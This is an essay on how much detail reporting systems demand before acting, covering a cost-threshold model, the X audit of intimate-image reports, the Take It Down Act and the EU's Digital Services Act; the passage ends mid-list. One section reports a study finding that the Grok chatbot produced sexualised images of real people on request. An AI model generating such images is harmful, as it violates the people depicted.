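# How much a person must specify before an AI gatekeeper acts

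## What a person must state before an automated system acts

Social media companies, software projects, employers and AI developers receive more complaints than their staff can read, and many now put software between the person complaining and anyone who could help. The software may be a form with a menu, a classifier that ranks a queue, or a chatbot. The person who raises the concern is the *reporter*, and the system that receives it and determines whether anything happens is the *gatekeeper*. Before the gatekeeper acts, the reporter usually has to give details and evidence, choose the correct category, and show some persistence. Together, these requirements are the *burden of specification*.

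An ordinary report shows what a person must specify. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a message asking a teenager on Instagram to sell nude photographs of themselves. Bejar had led Facebook's safety engineering until 2015 and later advised Instagram. He wrote that in September 2023 neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

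A teenager who tries anyway has to describe the harm, and the message alone may not show it. In half of the experiences that teenagers flagged to Bejar's team as most intense, the content looked benign to outsiders. A remark that means nothing to a stranger may be the tenth that week from the same classmate, which only the reporter knows.

A person filing a report must also choose a reason from a menu. All four platforms in *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of safety settings for teenagers, required this. If no reason fits, the person must pick a wrong one or abandon the report. Few users can state a platform's rules, as Blackwell notes in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), so even a menu that lists the right reason may not help much.

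The teenager must also keep a message they would rather delete as evidence, and trust that the sender will not learn who complained. If they hear nothing back, they may have to send the same report again, because X offered no obvious way to track an outcome when *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) examined it. Silence can also discourage later reports. Several abuse victims in *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) had stopped reporting because earlier attempts had frustrated them.

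### Taking in, sorting and deciding

"AI handles the reports" can mean different things. An intake system collects the concern, perhaps by asking questions in a chat window. A sorting system performs *triage*, which means it estimates how valid and urgent each report is and sends it to a queue. A deciding system removes the post, bans the account or closes the complaint with no person involved. Blackwell describes companies that use machine learning to detect violations and sometimes to enforce the rules.

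People who report content can rarely tell whether software alone decides what to remove or people review its decisions. Among the 25 people Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets*, some were sure that software made every removal decision, while one thought people checked its work.

It matters whether an automated system makes decisions, ranks cases or handles intake, because the errors leave different traces. Someone can appeal a wrong decision, but a wrong ranking looks like delay. When a person drops out partway through intake, there may be no report for an auditor to find later.

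### The threshold for action

The person or system deciding whether to act can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is action on an unfounded concern. A *missed case* is a valid concern that leads to no action, including one that the reporter never managed to submit.

Let a false alarm cost A and a missed case cost B, and let correct choices cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the concern is valid, given everything the gatekeeper has in hand. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × B. Acting is better when

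(1 − p) × A < p × B,

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B).

That fraction is the *threshold for action*. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm (A = 1, B = 9), the threshold is 1/10, so the gatekeeper should act on any concern that is more than 10% likely to be valid. If the two errors are equally bad (A = B), the threshold is 1/2.

Legal theorists use the same reasoning for standards of proof, though there the opposite error is worse. According to *Legal Probabilism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court needs a 90% probability of guilt. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a machine learning paper, Elkan (2001) concludes that it can be right to act on the less probable possibility, though people tend to resist this. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large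 card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Only the ratio of A to B matters, and it depends on which action the gatekeeper takes. Hiding a picture for a day does the accused person little harm, but deleting their account may take away their livelihood. A report with little detail can therefore justify hiding the picture and fall far short of justifying deleting the account. A gatekeeper that uses the same threshold for every action is probably using the wrong one for most of them.

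With a 10% threshold, there are nine false alarms for every valid report only among reports whose probability of being valid is exactly 10%. The overall ratio depends on how the probabilities are spread across all the reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about verdicts.

Good detail in a report raises or lowers p, the probability that the report is valid. Missing detail mostly leaves p at the average for reports of that kind, and a gatekeeper should treat vagueness as evidence that nothing happened only if false reports tend to be vaguer than true ones. If the threshold for acting is 10%, a report that already looks 30% likely to be valid justifies action. Asking another question is then worth the delay only if some possible answer would push p below 10% or change which action makes sense.

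### A thousand harmed people

The formula covers only the reports people submit, but a demand for detail also affects who submits one. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the same kind of abuse has harmed 1,000 people, all of them truthful.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want to report something, 60% finish a short form. Only half of their reports lead to action, because reviewers cannot work out what happened in the others, so 300 people get action. With a long form, only 25% finish, but their reports are more complete and 90% lead to action, which makes 225 people. A third option is to keep the short form and add one question, chosen to fill the gap in what the person wrote. If 60% again finish the short form, 80% of them answer the question, and 85% of those who answer get action, the total is 408 people.

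| Design (invented numbers) | Completed reports | People who get action | Upheld-report rate | People without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | 600 | 300 | 50% | 700 |
| Long form | 250 | 225 | 90% | 775 |
| Short form plus one question | 480 | 408 | 85% | 592 |

A manager who looked only at the upheld-report rate, the share of completed reports that lead to action, would choose the long form, even though it helps the fewest people. Its higher rate is a *selection effect*, because the rate excludes the 750 people who never finished. None of the improvement comes from screening out false reports, since nobody in the example lied.

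The ranking would change with different numbers. The long form would match the short one if a third of the 1,000 finished it, and adding the extra question beats the plain short form only if at least 59% of people answer it. So the figure to ask for is how many people give up at each step. Bejar wants regulators to make companies publish that figure every quarter, along with the share of reports that lead to a removal or a ban.

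His own figures suggest how large the omitted group can be. In 2021 he told Facebook's leadership that 51% of Instagram users in surveys had a negative experience each week, that 1% of those people reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 100,000 users, 51,000 would have a negative experience, 510 would report it, and about ten would get the content removed. The figures do not show why the rest did not report, and many of the experiences may have involved content that broke no rule.

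In Bejar's earlier work at Facebook, more teenagers finished a series of questions about bullying and harassment after his team made it longer. When the team first offered the questions to 13- and 14-year-olds, 11% completed them. The final version had more steps and covered a wider variety of problems in language tested with teenagers, and 82% completed it. These figures are Bejar's recollections of internal results, and they count completed support conversations, not removed posts. Still, the increase is large, and it suggests that people give up more readily on questions that don't fit their problem than on long lists of questions that do.

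Facebook is also a real example of a gatekeeper whose statistics improved as complaints fell. *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, from Fox Business, reports what the Wall Street Journal found in internal documents. In 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its AI look more successful in public statistics than it was. A Journal passage quoted on Slashdot says that Facebook also added "friction" to the reporting process, which sharply reduced complaints. Facebook said it had since rolled some of it back.

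In ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*, the company answered more broadly that what matters most is prevalence, the share of the material people see that breaks the rules. An advantage of prevalence is that it is measured from a sample of views, so it does not depend on anyone filing a report. But it can look tiny compared with what people experience. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) compares Facebook's figure for bullying and harassment, 0.08% of content views, with surveys in which 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds said someone had bullied them in the past week. Both figures can be true, because 0.08% is one view in 1,250, and a teenager who scrolls past several thousand posts a week will see a few that break the rule. Prevalence also covers only what the company's rules define as bullying.

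### Harms without a name

Many people drop out long before they see a form. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path from injury to dispute into naming (recognising that an experience has been injurious), blaming (holding someone responsible for it) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). For example, shipyard workers with asbestosis took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and the disease became a basis for compensation only once they saw their condition as a problem. The three argue that most cases end at the early stages, while institutions see only the claims. They suspected that reforms such as small claims courts might even widen inequality, by helping those who had already got as far as a claim. A better report form would likewise do nothing for a teenager who thinks that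 messages from strangers about nude photographs are a normal part of Instagram.

Other people know that something is wrong but lack the shared concepts to say what. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice* when the gap exists because society has shut people like them out of shaping those concepts. In her best-known example, Carmita Wood quit her job at Cornell University after persistent sexual advances from her boss, then applied for unemployment insurance on a form that required her to explain why she had left. The concept of sexual harassment was not yet widely understood, so she gave "personal reasons", and the authorities denied her claim. Falbo (2022) argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that filling such gaps is not enough, since distorting concepts can crowd out an accurate one that already exists. Unlike Wood, Instagram's teenagers in 2023 had the words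 they needed, but the menu did not include them. That is closer to what Kristie Dotson, one of the philosophers Falbo discusses, calls contributory injustice, in which people in dominant positions choose not to use concepts that others have already worked out. It is hard to tell from outside whether Instagram left the words out by choice or by neglect.

### The case for demanding detail

A report affects the person being reported, whose interests matter too. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had friends whose accounts were suspended after hostile groups reported them for invented offences. False-reporting campaigns have also led platforms to remove health information for transgender people, according to *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025). If one click is enough, groups that can organise the most reports have the advantage. If reporters must state which rule a post broke, and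 where, the accused can respond to a specific claim and a reviewer can check it.

Bejar's figures support this side as well. Well over 90% of the issues that people reported to Facebook in his time broke no company policy. A report alone therefore had less than a 10% chance of pointing to a violation, which is below the threshold for removal even if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The gatekeeper needs more evidence before it removes anything, but it can get that evidence by looking at the post instead of asking the reporter. Checking for a policy violation is also a narrow test of whether a report is valid, because many of the worst experiences involved content that looked harmless.

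Detail also makes it possible to fix the problem. A programmer may not be able to fix a crash without knowing what triggered it, so some coding agents ask clarifying questions before they start. Bejar's team asked teenagers what was happening, what they felt and how strongly, and matched the help to their answers. When the team added options such as "someone is being annoying", fewer reports needed review, and reviewers had more time for the ones they could act on.

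In the invented example, the long form leaves 75 more harmed people without action than the short form. Under the threshold formula, if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the long form is worth having only if it prevents more than 675 false alarms. If the two errors are equally bad, it has to prevent more than 75. A long form might well do that when people report on impulse. It looks much less promising against an organised campaign, because campaigners can share a template, while someone who has really been harmed has to fill in the form alone.

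## Intimate images, two report forms on X and a 48-hour law

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual pictures and videos shared without the agreement of the person they show. Some are real, and others are made with AI tools that need only an ordinary photograph of a face. In 2024, a woman who found such a picture of herself on X (formerly Twitter) could ask for its removal by reporting it either as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit, or as a breach of her copyright.

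Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tried both report forms with the same pictures. Within 25 hours, X had removed all 25 images reported under copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity.

The copyright report was much longer than the other, so the audit appears to count against the view that demanding detail keeps people from getting help. But the way the experiment worked suggests that the detail itself had little effect.

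### Fifty pictures of women who do not exist

The researchers generated five nude pictures, each of a different invented woman, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image search that none resembled a real person. They posted all five from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts, all with the same three pornographic hashtags and no other text. They then used five more accounts, one for each invented woman, to report every post separately. Each of these accounts reported five copies of that woman's picture as non-consensual nudity and the other five as copyright infringement.

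The nudity reports came first, 10 to 12 days after the pictures appeared, and the copyright reports followed about a week later. Copyright removals took 20 hours on average, and the fastest took about 13. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts that had posted the images reported for copyright. It neither penalized nor messaged the accounts in the nudity group, although it had promised in its policy to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who first posts such material.

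The 50 posts were not independent trials. X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so a single decision may have covered each batch. Counting each batch once leaves ten cases, five removed and five ignored. Even on this stricter count, luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the form had made no difference, the chance that the five removed batches would all be copyright batches was 1 in 252.

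### What each form required

For the nudity report, the researchers gave X a link to the post and a message of three short sentences. The woman wrote that the photo was of her, that she did not consent to the post, and that X should remove it immediately.

They had planned to send almost the same message with the copyright reports, changing only the claim that the photo showed her to a claim that she owned it. In a trial run, X asked for more information, so the final version added the declarations required by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law on online copyright. The woman declared in good faith that nobody had authorised the use, swore under penalty of perjury that she could act for the owner, and acknowledged that she might owe damages if she knowingly lied. The form also required her full name, email address, street address and job, a description of the picture,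 and a link to the original.

The two reports had very different legal effects. Under the DMCA, a platform keeps its protection from damages for its users' copyright infringement only if it removes the material promptly after a proper notice. A *notice* is a report in the form a law requires, which starts a legal duty for the platform. The nudity report started no such duty, so if X ignored one, it broke only its own rule. Another US law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects platforms from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from copyright claims.

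### Liability, detail, staff and software

Legal liability is the explanation that best fits the result, and the one the lead author, Qiwei Li, prefers. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan article, quotes Li saying that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". The article announced the paper for the October 2026 meeting of CSCW, a conference on computing and social life. The experiment dates from 2024, before any federal law required platforms to remove NCII.

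But the copyright reports carried more detail as well as more legal weight, and the trial run suggests that X would not act on a copyright claim without that detail. Separating the two effects would require a long nudity report with a street address, a link to an original photo and a sworn statement. The audit did not include one, so it cannot rule out that such a report would have worked.

There are good reasons to doubt it, though. The extra detail was almost worthless as evidence. The women did not exist, and the researchers had picked their addresses at random and their jobs from a list of common ones, yet X removed the pictures anyway. In another trial run, the researchers put a visible watermark on the original picture, which should make a claim of ownership more believable, but it made no difference to the removal time. X also replied to the short copyright message by asking for the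 missing information. It asked for nothing more in response to the nudity reports, so whoever filed them had no way of knowing whether they lacked detail.

The difficulty of judging consent is a weak defense of X, because nobody can judge copyright ownership from a picture either. X allows consensual pornography, and nobody can tell from a nude picture with pornographic hashtags whether the woman agreed to its publication. For both kinds of report, X had only the word of a new account with no profile photo.

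Another possible explanation is that X had more people working on copyright. The number of reports does not obviously explain the difference. According to Li and colleagues, X received more than 150,000 copyright notices in a year. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard review of seven platforms' report forms by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, cites X's own count of 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. That is about the same rate, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different years. If X did put more staff on copyright, the most likely reason is that ignoring copyright notices could cost it money, so staffing would be the way liability took effect rather than a separate explanation.

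A sorting system may also have ranked the nudity reports by how many people had seen each post. The pictures averaged about eight views each over three weeks, so a queue that put popular posts first might never have reached them. The audit doesn't rule this out. Ranking by views would be a bad rule for NCII, because eight viewers can do a lot of damage if they are colleagues of the person pictured.

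The researchers saw only the outcomes of the reports, not whether a person or a machine handled them. The batch removals are equally consistent with a moderator clearing several reports from the same name and with software that groups similar cases. The audit therefore measures the gatekeeper as a whole and does not show that an AI system turned the women away.

### What a report costs a real person

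The copyright route worked perfectly for the invented women, but it could be risky for a real person, because X emailed each poster the entire copyright report, including the reporter's name and address. A survivor who reports a violent former partner this way may reveal to them where she lives.

Many people cannot honestly use this route, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. They own the copyright in a selfie, but usually not in a picture that a partner took or a hidden camera recorded. Some companies will file copyright claims for a fee, but Li and colleagues note that many survivors cannot afford the fee.

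Any report, under any rule, also requires the person to find the picture and look at it again. Harlan and colleagues point out that searching for it can make things worse, because repeated searches may push the picture up in search results and recommendations, and an abuser who has installed spyware on the survivor's phone may see what she is doing.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had reported intimate-image abuse to platforms. They presented the study, *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, in 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Participants had reported the abuse to get the material removed and to stop the perpetrators from doing more. They had to fit complicated abuse into narrow categories, and platforms often denied that anything was wrong, ignored them or penalised them. In one case that Harlan and colleagues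 retell, a survivor had blocked the perpetrator so many times that Reddit would no longer let her file a report. Many participants left platforms they had relied on for company and support.

The interviewers call this *institutional betrayal*, a term psychologists use for the further harm an institution does when it responds badly to someone who depends on it. The concept separates the harm done by the perpetrator, which a platform cannot undo, from the harm a platform can reduce by redesigning a form that makes people feel worse.

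Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is, so Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. Over half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse received no response from the platform, and 41% had reported the content more than three times to try to get one, which is the persistence part of the burden of specification.

### Free text or a menu

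De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting non-consensual pornography*, looked at 45 platforms where someone might post such material and found three ways of reporting it. Some platforms gave people an empty text box in which to describe the abuse. Others offered a menu with an option that correctly described the problem, and the rest offered a menu with no correct option.

The researchers then built a prototype and asked 39 people to imagine a scenario and report six blurred images as non-consensual pornography. Every participant tried all three styles. The study measured whether people completed the report, how clear it was, how much time and how many clicks it took, and how the experience felt. It found trade-offs between clarity, efficiency and distress, so a designer cannot improve all three just by choosing one style.

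These trade-offs are plausible. A text box lets people report circumstances that no menu covers, but they have to put the abuse into words. A menu spares them that if it includes the right option. The participants were not reporting pictures of themselves, so the experiment probably understates the distress that real victims feel, perhaps by a lot.

De Angeli and colleagues also noticed a tension between two aims of the EU's Victims' Rights Directive. Victims should be able to explain the circumstances of a crime clearly and hand over their evidence, but they should also be protected from *secondary victimisation*, the harm caused by how people and institutions respond to them. A single form cannot easily serve both aims. It may not need to, because the police need a full account to prosecute somebody, while a platform needs far less to take down a picture. A platform could ask for the minimum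 first and let the victim add a fuller account once the picture is gone.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, moves some way in that direction. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls it the first comprehensive federal enforcement scheme for NCII on platforms. One part makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. The other part has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026 and requires them to remove the images on request. A valid request is in writing and has four elements:

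1. the physical or electronic signature of the person in the image, or of someone with authority to act for them;
2. identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to find it;
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, along with any relevant information that would help the platform determine this;
4. contact details.

This is close to the three sentences that the women in the audit sent X, plus a signature and contact details. The person does not have to own the picture or swear an oath. The law mostly changes what the platform must do. Once it has a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties, and Hindi gives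 the penalty as $53,088 per violation. If a platform removes something in good faith that turns out to be lawful, the person who posted it cannot hold the platform liable.

| | Nudity report on X, 2024 | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Person in the image | Copyright owner or agent | Person in the image or representative |
| Main statement | I did not consent | I own this, and I swear I may act | I believe in good faith that this is non-consensual |
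| Deadline in law | None | Prompt removal | 48 hours |
| Platform's risk if it does nothing | None in law | Copyright damages | Civil penalty per violation |
| Legal risk of a knowingly false report | None specific | Damages and perjury | None specific in the Act |
| Removed in the 2024 audit | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Law not yet in force |

The duty to remove copies could save people a lot of work. When Li and colleagues tested duplicates in 2024, a successful copyright report about one post left the same picture online elsewhere, even when the same account had posted both. Platforms can find copies by computing a *hash*, a short code derived from the image, and comparing it with the hashes of other uploads. A British service called StopNCII lets adults create a hash on their own phone and share only the code with participating platforms, so no stranger has to look at the picture. However,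 a crop or a small edit may prevent a match. An AI tool can also produce a new version in seconds, and the person then has to make a new request.

That is one reason Li is only partly hopeful. "The law still leaves survivors doing the work", Li told Hindi, meaning they have to search, document, report, keep watch and start again on the next website.

The request also fails if the picture does not meet the Act's definition of an intimate image, broadly one that shows nudity or sexual conduct. This matters for sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot built into X. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated an image. In about 3% of them, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted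 were private individuals.

Not all of these requests were for nudity. In 54% of the abusive conversations the user wanted a more sexualised outfit, and in 42% they wanted clothes removed or more skin exposed (many asked for both). Someone shown in a computer-generated bunny costume may well feel violated and still have no right to removal within 48 hours. In that case they would have to rely on X's own rules.

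### What platforms had built by the deadline

Harlan and colleagues reviewed the report forms of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026, taking their last screenshots the day before the deadline. What a person had to know varied a lot by platform. Reddit listed both "Non-consensual intimate media" and "US Take It Down Act" in its first menu. Google had the plainest wording, "It shows a sexual image of me". On X, people had to choose "Private or Non-Consensual Content" before they saw an option for the Act, and on Facebook they had to start from either bullying or adult content.

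Snapchat's first menu included an option for people whose nudes someone had leaked or was threatening to leak. The option is easy to understand, but it implies that the picture is real and once belonged to the person reporting it, which isn't true of an AI fake. An earlier review by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Harlan and colleagues cite, counted 31 terms for NCII across eight platforms. Someone whose picture has spread to five sites may have to learn several of these terms to report it.

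X's form for the Act also prompted people for more details about what was happening, and Snapchat told them to be as detailed as possible, though the Act requires only a brief statement. Snapchat also asked people to report twice, once in the app and once on the web, because this would help it respond better. Harlan and colleagues see some value in a text box, since it lets people describe abuse that no menu covers. But they want platforms to tell people whether it is optional and whether a person or software will read it. Otherwise a survivor may spend an hour writing a painful account that has no effect on the decision.

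None of the seven platforms gave a clear timeline for a decision. On TikTok and X, the picture disappeared from the feed of the person who reported it, but everyone else could still see it. This spares the survivor from seeing the picture, but she is probably more worried about other people seeing it.

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, checked 16 apps and websites three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 to see whether people could report AI-generated intimate images at all. By the deadline it had found some way to report them on every one except Apple's App Store. Bluesky had an option for deepfakes, but only for people with an account, and Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services could also make the free forms harder to find by pushing them down the search results.

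Both reviews examined the forms but did not test whether reports led to removals. In 2024, X had a nudity report form and a strict policy, but neither led to the removal of any pictures.

### Enforcement since May

On the day the platforms' duties took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act on valid requests or have no process for making them. It had already written to 15 large companies, including X, to remind them of the deadline. A day later it warned a dozen sites offering "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude. It told the sites that its staff had reason to believe they were breaking the Act. The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the agency threatened them with the full civil penalty for each offence.

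Those letters are warnings to small, unpopular businesses. For people dealing with a large platform, the agency has mostly offered guidance. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, tells people to complain to the agency if the picture is still up after 48 hours. The FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announces a December event to explain the law to librarians. Both will help some people, but someone whose request a platform ignores now has to file a second report, about the platform, while the picture stays up.

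The 2024 audit cannot show whether X now obeys the law, but Fontana and colleagues still rely on it for their account of how X handles these reports, in a paper that will appear at a 2027 conference. The most direct test would be to repeat the audit with Take It Down requests in place of copyright notices. If X removed those pictures within two days, short reports would have worked once they had legal force, and the case that liability matters more than detail would be much stronger.

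There is also some early evidence on whether the law discourages people from making the images. Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, studied three forums where people create them and found that the new US rules did not reduce activity there.

### False reports and wrongful removals

The main objection to the Act is that it makes removal too easy. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the US helpline for victims of NCII and so has good reason to want fast removal, warned when the law passed that it has no safeguards against false complaints. Harlan and colleagues report that the Initiative is also concerned that people whose lawful posts are removed may have no remedy, because the Act protects platforms that remove posts in good faith.

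Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, described the likely result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about false reports against transgender people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech the administration dislikes. President Trump has told Congress he intends to use the law for himself.

Her reasoning fits the threshold formula. Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $10 in annoyed users, and the FTC penalises one ignored request in a hundred. Ignoring a valid request then costs the platform about $531 on average, so it should remove anything with more than about a 2% chance of being NCII. A wrongful removal may do far more than $10 of harm, but the person who posted the picture bears it. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X. A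 platform that expects no penalty has little reason to remove anything, so the law could lead one platform to remove legitimate images and another to leave NCII up.

Between October and December 2025, people appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions about adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored the content in 750,000 cases, or 84%. Harlan and colleagues question the accuracy of the first decisions on this basis. The figure covers all adult nudity, not just NCII, and people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Still, it suggests that quick decisions about nude images are often wrong and that appeals can correct many of them.

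The X audit suggests that a longer form would not prevent this. Each of its 25 copyright reports was in the name of a person who did not exist. The reports came with sworn statements, street addresses and legal warnings, and X acted on all of them. Requiring details that nobody checks puts off honest people more than dishonest ones, because a survivor has to give her real address and accept that the perpetrator will see it, while a liar can invent one.

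The argument on the survivors' side is that removal must be fast. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so a platform that takes the full 48 hours may obey the law and still leave a picture up through the period when most people see it. Harlan and colleagues want platforms to remove a picture as soon as the person in it states that it is non-consensual, check afterwards, and restore it if the report turns out to be wrong.

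In the first half of 2025, Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media and took action on 49.7% of them. If it had removed every reported image before reviewing it, it would have acted on about 69,000 more reports. Some of those were surely false. Others may have been true but impossible to prove, or repeats of earlier reports, and the published figures do not separate them. Harlan and colleagues ask platforms to publish the share of reported images that turn out not to be NCII, which would show how much of a problem false reports are.

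A low threshold for action is easier to justify when a removal lasts only a few days. A sex worker whose picture is wrongly removed loses some income before getting it back. That loss is real, but usually smaller than the harm of having strangers, colleagues and relatives see a picture never meant for them. The argument is weaker for political material, where a delay of a few days before an election can matter as much as a permanent ban.

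All of this depends on the picture coming back, but the Take It Down Act doesn't require an appeal, which is a serious gap. Under copyright law, the person who posted something can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores it unless the claimant goes to court. Congress could add an appeal to the Act without making the first request any longer. It could also add a penalty for knowingly false requests, as copyright law has, but a warning about damages and perjury might frighten off people who are telling the truth. An appeal is safer because the poster would have to provide evidence of consent, such as a signed release, after the picture is down.

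## Reports of illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act

While the Take It Down Act covers one kind of picture, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, from a banned flag to an advertisement for a fake investment. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 16 requires every company, however small, that stores material for its users to let anyone report illegal material electronically.

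Reporting is harder under a law as broad as the DSA. Someone who finds a nude picture of herself only has to state that she did not agree to its publication, whereas someone who reports a post as illegal has to explain why it is illegal, and most people have never read a criminal code. The DSA makes platforms responsible for helping people write these explanations. Meta's reporting tools suggest that platforms have been slow to do so, and in the main experiment on using AI to help, neither of the two designs tested improved the explanations people wrote.

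### What a notice should contain

Under Article 16, a platform has to make it easy to send a notice with four elements:

1. a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the reporter considers the material illegal;
2. its exact location, such as a web address;
3. the reporter's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse offences;
4. a statement that the reporter believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

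A Take It Down request must include every item on a similar list to be valid. Article 16 addresses its list to platforms, whose reporting tools must be easy to access and use and must help people write precise, well-supported notices. The article does not say that an incomplete notice is worthless.

Recital 50, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the DSA, adds that the reporting tool should be close to the material being reported and at least as easy to find and use as the tool for reporting breaches of the platform's own rules. The tool should let people report several items at once. It should also let them choose whether to identify themselves, although some claims make sense only if the platform knows who is making them.

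A platform that makes people copy out the web address of a post on their screen is asking for something it already has. The explanation is the only element it cannot fill in for them, and it is also the hardest to write. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* that the DSA does not specify how a reporting tool should help with it.

### When the platform has to act

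If a notice includes contact details, the platform must confirm receipt and later tell the reporter what it decided and how to challenge the decision. If software processed the notice or made the decision, the platform must disclose that too. It must also give a statement of reasons to the person whose post it restricts. The DSA requires decisions to be timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective, but it sets no deadline like the 48 hours in the American law.

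A hosting company is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. A notice gives it *actual knowledge* only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Once it has that knowledge, it loses its protection from liability unless it promptly removes the material or blocks access to it.

How much a reporter must write therefore depends on the post. One post in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment offers opioid painkillers without a prescription, and a link to it with the words "illegal drug sale" would probably be enough. Another invented post in their materials, set in a local Facebook group, claims that a bakery's owner poisons his customers. Nobody at Facebook can tell from the post whether that is true. The owner would have to add evidence, perhaps from a recent hygiene inspection, before Facebook could be said to know that the post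 was illegal.

Under the DSA, a complete form is not sufficient, because the illegality must also be apparent. By contrast, the copyright route in the X audit required only a notice with the right declarations, even though every claimant was fictional. The DSA's approach protects people better against false reports, but it makes reporting harder for truthful people whose cases are complicated.

As another safeguard against false reports, the DSA requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. In one respect this is better than requiring a long form, because it adds no work for a person who reports once and tells the truth. It works less well against a campaign in which a thousand people each send one false notice.

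### Facebook's form for German law

Sekwenz and colleagues reproduce the form that Facebook offered for reporting illegal content in Germany. The person reporting chose a country and then a type of legal issue: intellectual property, defamation, privacy, or some other law. People who chose "some other law" saw a list of 22 provisions of German law, followed by the option "Something else".

The list included incitement to hatred and insult, which ordinary users might well need, but also treasonous forgery and three separate offences of forming criminal or terrorist organisations. Defamation appeared twice, as a type of legal issue and as one of the provisions, so someone reporting defamation had to guess which option Facebook wanted. Germany regulated reports of illegal content before the DSA did, which may be why the form follows the criminal code so closely.

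The top of the form suggested that the reporter might want to consult a qualified lawyer. Hardly anyone will pay for legal advice before reporting a hateful comment, so the suggestion probably mainly discouraged people from reporting.

An ordinary flag was the easier option, and the form directed people to the Help Centre if they wanted to report a breach of Facebook's own rules. But Facebook could treat a flag as only a report that its rules had been broken, without the duties that come with a legal notice. A user who picks "hate speech" from the ordinary menu may not realise there is a difference.

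### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had failed to give users simple ways to report illegal content or effective ways to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

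According to *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, a news report reposted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the Commission thought that Meta had added unnecessary steps and used *dark patterns* (interface designs that mislead or discourage people) in a way that could be "confusing and dissuading". It concluded that Meta's tools for flagging and removing illegal content might be ineffective. The Commission also objected to additional demands on users, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law.

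Meta then offered to change its tools, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made the offer legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives Meta four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) lists the main changes:

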